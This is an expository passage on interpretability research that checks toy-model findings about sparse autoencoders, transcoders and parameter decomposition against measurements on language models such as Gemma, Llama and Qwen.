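The true features of most language models are unknown, so researchers cannot directly score how well a dictionary learning method recovers them. They can still check whether a problem seen in a toy model also appears in a language model. This check is more informative when the toy result came first, because the problem might not have appeared in the language model. A toy model built afterwards to explain something researchers had already seen shows only that their explanation is possible.

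### Scores that random dictionaries also reach

In toy models, SAEs can reconstruct activations well but still miss most of the planted features. The Conjecture team saw this in 2022 when they set the sparsity penalty too low. Korznikov and colleagues found it again with newer SAE designs, then asked whether the usual quality scores for language-model SAEs would reveal this failure.

They trained SAEs on the running vectors of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding one part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. A frozen-decoder SAE keeps its random write directions and learns the rest, and a frozen-encoder SAE does the same with its read directions. In a soft-frozen SAE, the write directions can change during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance is for JumpReLU SAEs with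 160 active latents, and the editing score is for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 or more.

| SAE | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The editing score measures whether an edit can change one fact about an entity, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others. The baselines did even better on two other tests. A classifier that used a single latent to detect a concept was right 70 percent of the time with either a frozen or a fully trained decoder. Verbal descriptions of latents predicted when they would fire, with an accuracy of 88 percent for soft-frozen BatchTopK SAEs and 90 percent for fully trained ones.

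The soft-frozen baseline is less random than its name suggests. Because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it. The SAEs for Gemma had 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions. If the starting directions cover the space evenly, the one nearest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.10 with it, and training can raise this to about 0.68. Such a dictionary would fall below a recovery threshold of 0.8 on nearly every feature, even if it had learned a great deal. Its high scores show that the tests cannot distinguish approximate directions from exact ones.

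The frozen decoder's write directions are random, and it lost by a wide margin on the two measures that depend on them. A simpler explanation for its good result on concept detection is that the read directions were still trained and the classifier uses only the latents' firing. Chanin's audit found the same insensitivity when shuffling write directions among latents. The language-model results therefore count most strongly against using concept detection and verbal descriptions as evidence of recovery. They fit what the 2022 toy showed about reconstruction but cannot confirm it without true features to compare against.

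### Features that change with the random seed

SAEs can also be tested without knowing the true features, by training them from different random seeds and comparing what they learn. If the data determine a single correct dictionary and training finds it, the SAEs should agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. Similar disagreement appeared across several layers of three language models.

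What a 30 percent overlap between two SAEs implies about recovery depends on how many features the model has. If it has exactly as many features as each SAE has latents, two SAEs that each found more than 65 percent of them would share more than 30 percent, so at least one must have missed over a third. If the model has many more features than that, each SAE could have found real features that the other missed. Two random selections, each the size of the dictionary, would also overlap by about 30 percent if drawn from a list of features 3.3 times as long as the dictionary.

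In tests with planted features, TopK SAEs recovered far more of them than ReLU SAEs did, but on language models TopK SAEs depended more on the seed, even at the same sparsity. Both findings can hold because SAEs trained with different seeds can agree on the wrong directions, as they could in the toy with coloured shapes by learning the diagonal directions instead of the planted ones. Seed agreement is therefore a poor guide to which type of SAE to trust.

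Some of the disagreement may come from features that occupy more than one dimension. If a feature is a position in a plane, such as a point on a circle, many sets of directions in that plane can describe it equally well. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) describes a synthetic model with features of this kind. SAEs recovered each feature's subspace but split it into different latents from seed to seed. On language models, the latents that recurred across seeds carried most of the signal for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Researchers had already documented the disagreement, so the synthetic model explains it but did not predict it.

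The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference after 5 million tokens, but only 2 percent of the features closely matched the reference. After 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. Training that ends when reconstruction levels off would therefore end long before the features settle. Verbal descriptions sometimes worked better for the SAEs trained on less data.

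### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Olah's 2025 toy model showed that a transcoder can match a layer's outputs while getting its derivatives wrong. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this on language models in 2026. They compared every latent in 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons of the MLP that the transcoder replaced. As in their experiment on copies of a Gemma layer, they treated each gated neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activity. They call a latent a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely match those of one neuron, usually with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7.

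Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but fire more than ten times as often as other latents. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, they made up 6 percent of the dictionary and 58 percent of all activity; in Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 83 percent. In most of the Gemma transcoders, they made up a much smaller share of the active latents in early layers.

The neuron features also account for nearly all of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Using only the neuron features gave the same value, while using only the remaining latents gave about 0.05. A cosine of 0.3 is low, because even after ideal rescaling the transcoder's Jacobian would account for only 9 percent of the squared norm of the MLP's.

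The measure has no built-in bias towards single neurons. Suppose ten neurons are equally active, with perpendicular read directions and perpendicular write directions. A latent that reads and writes their average directions and a latent that copies one of the ten both have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, with the neurons' combined Jacobian. A latent for a feature spread over several neurons could therefore have scored well, but most of the latents that matched no single neuron did not.

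Part of the low total could come from interference terms, which Olah argued a good transcoder should leave out. Sparsity also limits how closely a transcoder can match. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons, as many as the transcoder had active latents, the cosine in late layers was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's, so a more faithful replacement with the same number of active units was possible. The toy model did predict that matching outputs would not guarantee matching derivatives. In the toy model, the cause was a latent that memorises a recurring input, which has not been tested in these transcoders.

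Neuron features were also more likely to recur when training used a different seed. The table gives counts for transcoders trained on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with a cosine threshold of 0.7 for both kinds of match.

| Transcoder | Latents found with both seeds | Neuron features | Latents that are both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 latents | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| TopK, 256,000 latents | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
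| TopK, 1 million latents | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 latents | 67,000 | 13,000 | at most 13,000 |

In the smallest TopK transcoder, 78 percent of the stable latents were neuron features. Making the dictionary about thirty times wider little more than doubled the number of stable latents, to roughly the number of neuron directions in the layer (20,480). The JumpReLU transcoder had three times as many stable latents as the TopK transcoder of similar width, but at most a fifth of them were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not know what the others represent. Their conclusion that stable structure consists mostly of neurons therefore holds for the TopK transcoders but not for the JumpReLU transcoder.

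Initialization matters in a similar way. In a wide TopK transcoder, the read directions of neuron features ended up almost perpendicular to their random starting directions. The read directions of other latents kept a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions, compared with near zero for two unrelated directions in 2,560 dimensions. Many of these latents had therefore moved only part of the way from a random direction. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the latents that remained active rotated substantially, whether or not they matched neurons.

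Shabalin and Piotrowski then initialized a transcoder's read directions to those of neurons, plus a little noise, and its write directions to zero. After training, 92 percent of latents had a read direction with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron's, compared with 11 percent after a random start. Training also reached the same loss sooner. But with about 262,000 latents and 20,480 neuron directions, roughly 13 latents started near each direction. The result shows that training leaves many latents near neuron directions, but not that it would move them there from elsewhere. In one such transcoder, 69 percent of the latents still did not meet the stricter definition of a neuron feature.

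### Word pairs and addition

The clearest evidence that transcoders do more than copy neurons comes from common word pairs such as "social security". For each of 1,500 such pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the transcoder latent and the neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected the pair. The passage that most strongly activated the latent contained the pair in 75.6 percent of cases, while the passage that most strongly activated the neuron never did.

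A word pair resembles a planted interaction because its detector must respond to two properties together and not to either one alone. No single language-model neuron fired most strongly on a chosen pair, but classifiers using eight neurons from one layer separated texts with and without the pair almost perfectly. This is consistent with Newgas's toy networks, which computed ANDs without dedicating any neuron to one pair.

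The transcoder could also have added these features on its own. Attention has already brought information about the first word into the MLP's input, so a transcoder can detect the pair whether or not the MLP uses that information. The results also depended on how the transcoder was trained. On Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder passed the check for 21.7 percent of pairs, compared with 2.6 percent for a plain TopK transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original model represents features like these.

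Earlier research traced two-number addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and removing them lowered accuracy from about 94 percent to 24 percent. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents in a transcoder for the same layer that write to the same part of the output. The write directions of 63 latents closely matched those of neurons, and the other 24 matched less well. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6 percent.

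They consider the 24 weaker matches artifacts of training because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But removing the 63 strong matches alone lowered accuracy only to 75.2 percent, so removing the other 24 as well lowered it by almost 45 more points. A more cautious reading is that the two groups partly compensate for each other's removal, so removing one alone understates its importance.

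### Cross-layer transcoders and the early layers

The Boolean toy showed that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a two-step computation with a lookup table in the first layer. The researchers had built the toy to explain why findings from per-layer transcoders often failed to reappear with cross-layer ones. They then used this explanation to make two new predictions about language models: cross-layer transcoders would have more active latents in early layers, and these latents would contribute more to the output.

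On GPT-2 small, the first prediction held. The first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Separate transcoders trained jointly on the same activations had similar numbers of active latents in every layer, so the activations themselves probably do not cause the imbalance. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers traced contributions to the most likely next word on several dozen prompts. Nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whereas it built up steadily with depth with per-layer transcoders. The Gemma comparison is weaker because the two kinds of transcoder came from different groups and differed in more than their cross-layer connections.

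One prompt shows how much the interpretation can depend on the tool. Gemma 2 2B correctly continues a passage of the MIT software license with "sell". In the circuit found with per-layer transcoders, features for lists of present-tense verbs helped to produce this word. These features also fired on 11 of 20 unrelated texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed the model's output from "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation. The intervention supports the per-layer account, but the true computation is unknown, and the researchers acknowledge that the model might use a shallow lookup table here.

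Newer results on a larger model qualify the claim about early layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base with 360 active latents per token, which could be divided among the 36 layers in any proportion. An even split would give each layer 10. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 each, and the last layer received less than one on average.

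How hard each layer is to reconstruct explains most of this pattern. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of latents in a layer had a correlation of 0.85 with the layer's reconstruction error when latents were split evenly. The first layers are an exception. Layer 3 received 13.8 latents although it was easy to reconstruct, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to how little it takes to write from an early layer to all later ones. In a JumpReLU version, the number of latents had the same peak in the middle layers and varied even more between layers. The incentive found in the toy model is therefore visible in Qwen, but it competes with the need to reconstruct difficult layers.

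Shabalin and Piotrowski add indirect evidence from two open cross-layer transcoders. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the layer it read from, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would features that several layers compute together, which cross-layer transcoders are meant to capture. Telling these explanations apart would require erasing the intermediate result between layers, as in the Boolean toy, and checking whether the language model's output changes.

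### Products in language models

Planted products matter for language models only if trained MLPs multiply features in a similar way. A Swish-gated neuron computes the bilinear product of its two readings, multiplied by a factor that is 0.73 at a gate reading of 1, 0.88 at 2 and 0.98 at 4. With GELU, the factor approaches 1 sooner, reaching 0.84 at a gate reading of 1 and 0.98 at 2. In the Gemma neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, the strongest activations nearly always had a positive gate reading, while the other reading was positive or negative about equally often. Strongly active neurons therefore come close to multiplying two readings, one of which can have either sign, but weakly active neurons do not. This conclusion rests on the layer's formula and on measurements of the neurons, not on a toy model.

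Bilinear language models have no gate, so an analyst can read the products from the weights. Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer bilinear transformer on TinyStories and trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers.

The main example is a feature that fires on words such as "not" and "never" and raises the probability of positive words such as "good". The strongest interactions pair an input feature for negation with one that predicts negative words. Neither kind of input feature interacts much with itself, so both have to be present for the feature to fire, as in a logical AND. The interaction matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66.

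This is almost exactly the pattern of a planted product. From the eigenvalues, the cosine between its two directions is

$$\frac{0.62 - 0.66}{0.62 + 0.66} \approx -0.03.$$

The two large eigenvalues thus describe one product of two nearly perpendicular readings. The correlation between this product and the feature's activation was 0.66 over all inputs and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. The second figure corresponds to 58 percent of the variance (0.76 squared), so a substantial part comes from other interactions or from the SAE's threshold. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this circuit because it was a good example.

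They tested the method more broadly on three bilinear language models with 6, 12 and 16 layers. Using only the largest eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with an SAE feature's activation. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. The general form of this result follows from the algebra of bilinear layers, which Sharkey set out in 2023. But the algebra doesn't limit how many products a layer adds up for one output, so it was a new finding that so few eigenvectors are enough.

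These correlations are weaker evidence for products than they seem, because they cover only inputs where the output feature is active. Suppose a feature is a product $x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary uniformly and independently between 0 and 1. A single squared eigenvector, $(x_1 + x_2)^2$, then has a correlation of about 0.97 with the product. The two differ clearly only when one of the inputs is missing, because the product is then zero and the square is not. The correlations leave out this case, whereas a toy model with a planted product would let an experimenter test the feature both with and without a missing input.

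Training the SAEs for longer also drastically improved the low-rank approximation, while other SAE metrics barely changed. Reconstruction on Gemma likewise levelled off long before individual features did. Errors in the SAE's output directions pass directly into the interaction matrices, so an analyst may conclude that a layer has no simple structure when the problem is the dictionary.

### Decomposing a small language model

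Parameter decomposition had recovered known mechanisms in several toy models before anyone applied it to a full language model. Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether it would also work on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on a large collection of text called the Pile. They split the model's 24 attention and MLP weight matrices into rank-one parts. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

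How well the parts reproduce the model depends on which parts remain active. The table gives the loss on held-out text (lower is better) and the share of the original training computation at which the model had reached the same loss.

| Parts kept | Loss | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with others partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
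| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The result for all parts is weak evidence about the mechanisms, because training requires the parts to add up to nearly the original weights. The later rows test the mechanisms better. In those rows, the decomposition keeps most of the model's performance but loses the improvements from late in training. Small reductions in loss take much more computation at that stage, so an increase of 0.23 is equivalent to removing 88 percent of the training computation.

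The method did worse on robustness to removal. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful way to remove parts that the method had marked as unimportant, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original. This divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8 (in the natural-log units usual for such losses). The removals found after 160 and 320 steps exceeded this limit, so they made the model confidently wrong.

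Superposition may make some of this failure unavoidable. The toy models showed that the method can find parts in superposition, but their scores measured directions and lengths or used random removals, so they did not establish how much robustness to expect. Running the same adversarial search on a planted network with a correct decomposition would show how quickly the divergence grows there, providing a baseline for the language-model figures.

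Another toy model, called ping-pong superposition, helps explain why some language-model decompositions needed the frequency term to separate unrelated computations. Its network runs 64 small circuits in layers only 21 units wide, with one circuit active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share a source or a target, so a single rank-one part can replace all eight circuits in a group.

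Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their method with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active units, their decomposition raised the loss less under all three ways of counting units. But they had trained the decomposition to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. When they trained the methods on matching objectives, the decomposition no longer had a consistent advantage, though it still held up better than the transcoders when they evaluated it on an objective it had not been trained on. The experiment supports parameter decomposition as a workable alternative for a small model, but doesn't show that the parts it finds are closer to the truth.

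### Where toys and language models differ

Activation functions limit how far results on planted bilinear layers carry over to ordinary MLPs. A gated layer may remove interference that a bilinear toy model passes on. But a dictionary that works on clean products may still fail on the many weak activations where the gate is only partly open. The dictionary's activation function also matters, since TopK and JumpReLU transcoders show a threefold difference in stable latents.

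Normalisation adds another interaction that most toys leave out. Before an MLP layer, a language model rescales its running vector to a roughly fixed length. In a bilinear layer with perpendicular features, the product then becomes proportional to

$$\frac{a_1 a_2}{\|x\|^2}.$$

If only features 1 and 2 are active, both at strength 1, this ratio is 1/2. Adding a third perpendicular feature at strength 1 reduces it to 1/3, although the layer does not multiply that feature by anything. In a language model, many features contribute to the length, so each has a smaller effect, but every active feature still slightly affects every product. Circuit tracing with cross-layer transcoders leaves out this effect by freezing the normalisation denominators, as Shi and colleagues describe.

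Normalisation can also distort the scores. Gemma 3 rescales each MLP's output as well as its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski had to correct for the learned weights in this step because, without the correction, fewer than ten neurons or latents dominated the Jacobian comparison in many layers. A planted model with normalisation would test whether a score still identifies the right products after such a correction.

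The features of real text are also correlated and often nested. Korznikov and colleagues sampled their planted features independently and argue that a more realistic setting would only make recovery harder. That is plausible for separating individual directions, but correlation can also let wrong products score well on output-based measures, as in an earlier example. This problem is inherent to word pairs, because the interesting pairs are those whose words occur together far more often than they would by chance.

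Finally, nobody knows how many features a language model has, or whether the number is well defined. In Gemma 3 4B, some neurons and transcoder latents respond most strongly at a particular character position within a line of text. Position varies gradually, so such latents could cover the range with a few wide peaks or many narrow ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski found two latents that matched the same neuron with slightly shifted peaks. In most toy tests, the experimenter knows how many features were planted and how many are active at once, and can choose the dictionary's settings to match. In a more realistic test, the experimenter would choose the settings without knowing either number, train dictionaries of several widths, and check whether the number of latents that recur across seeds levels off at the number of planted features.
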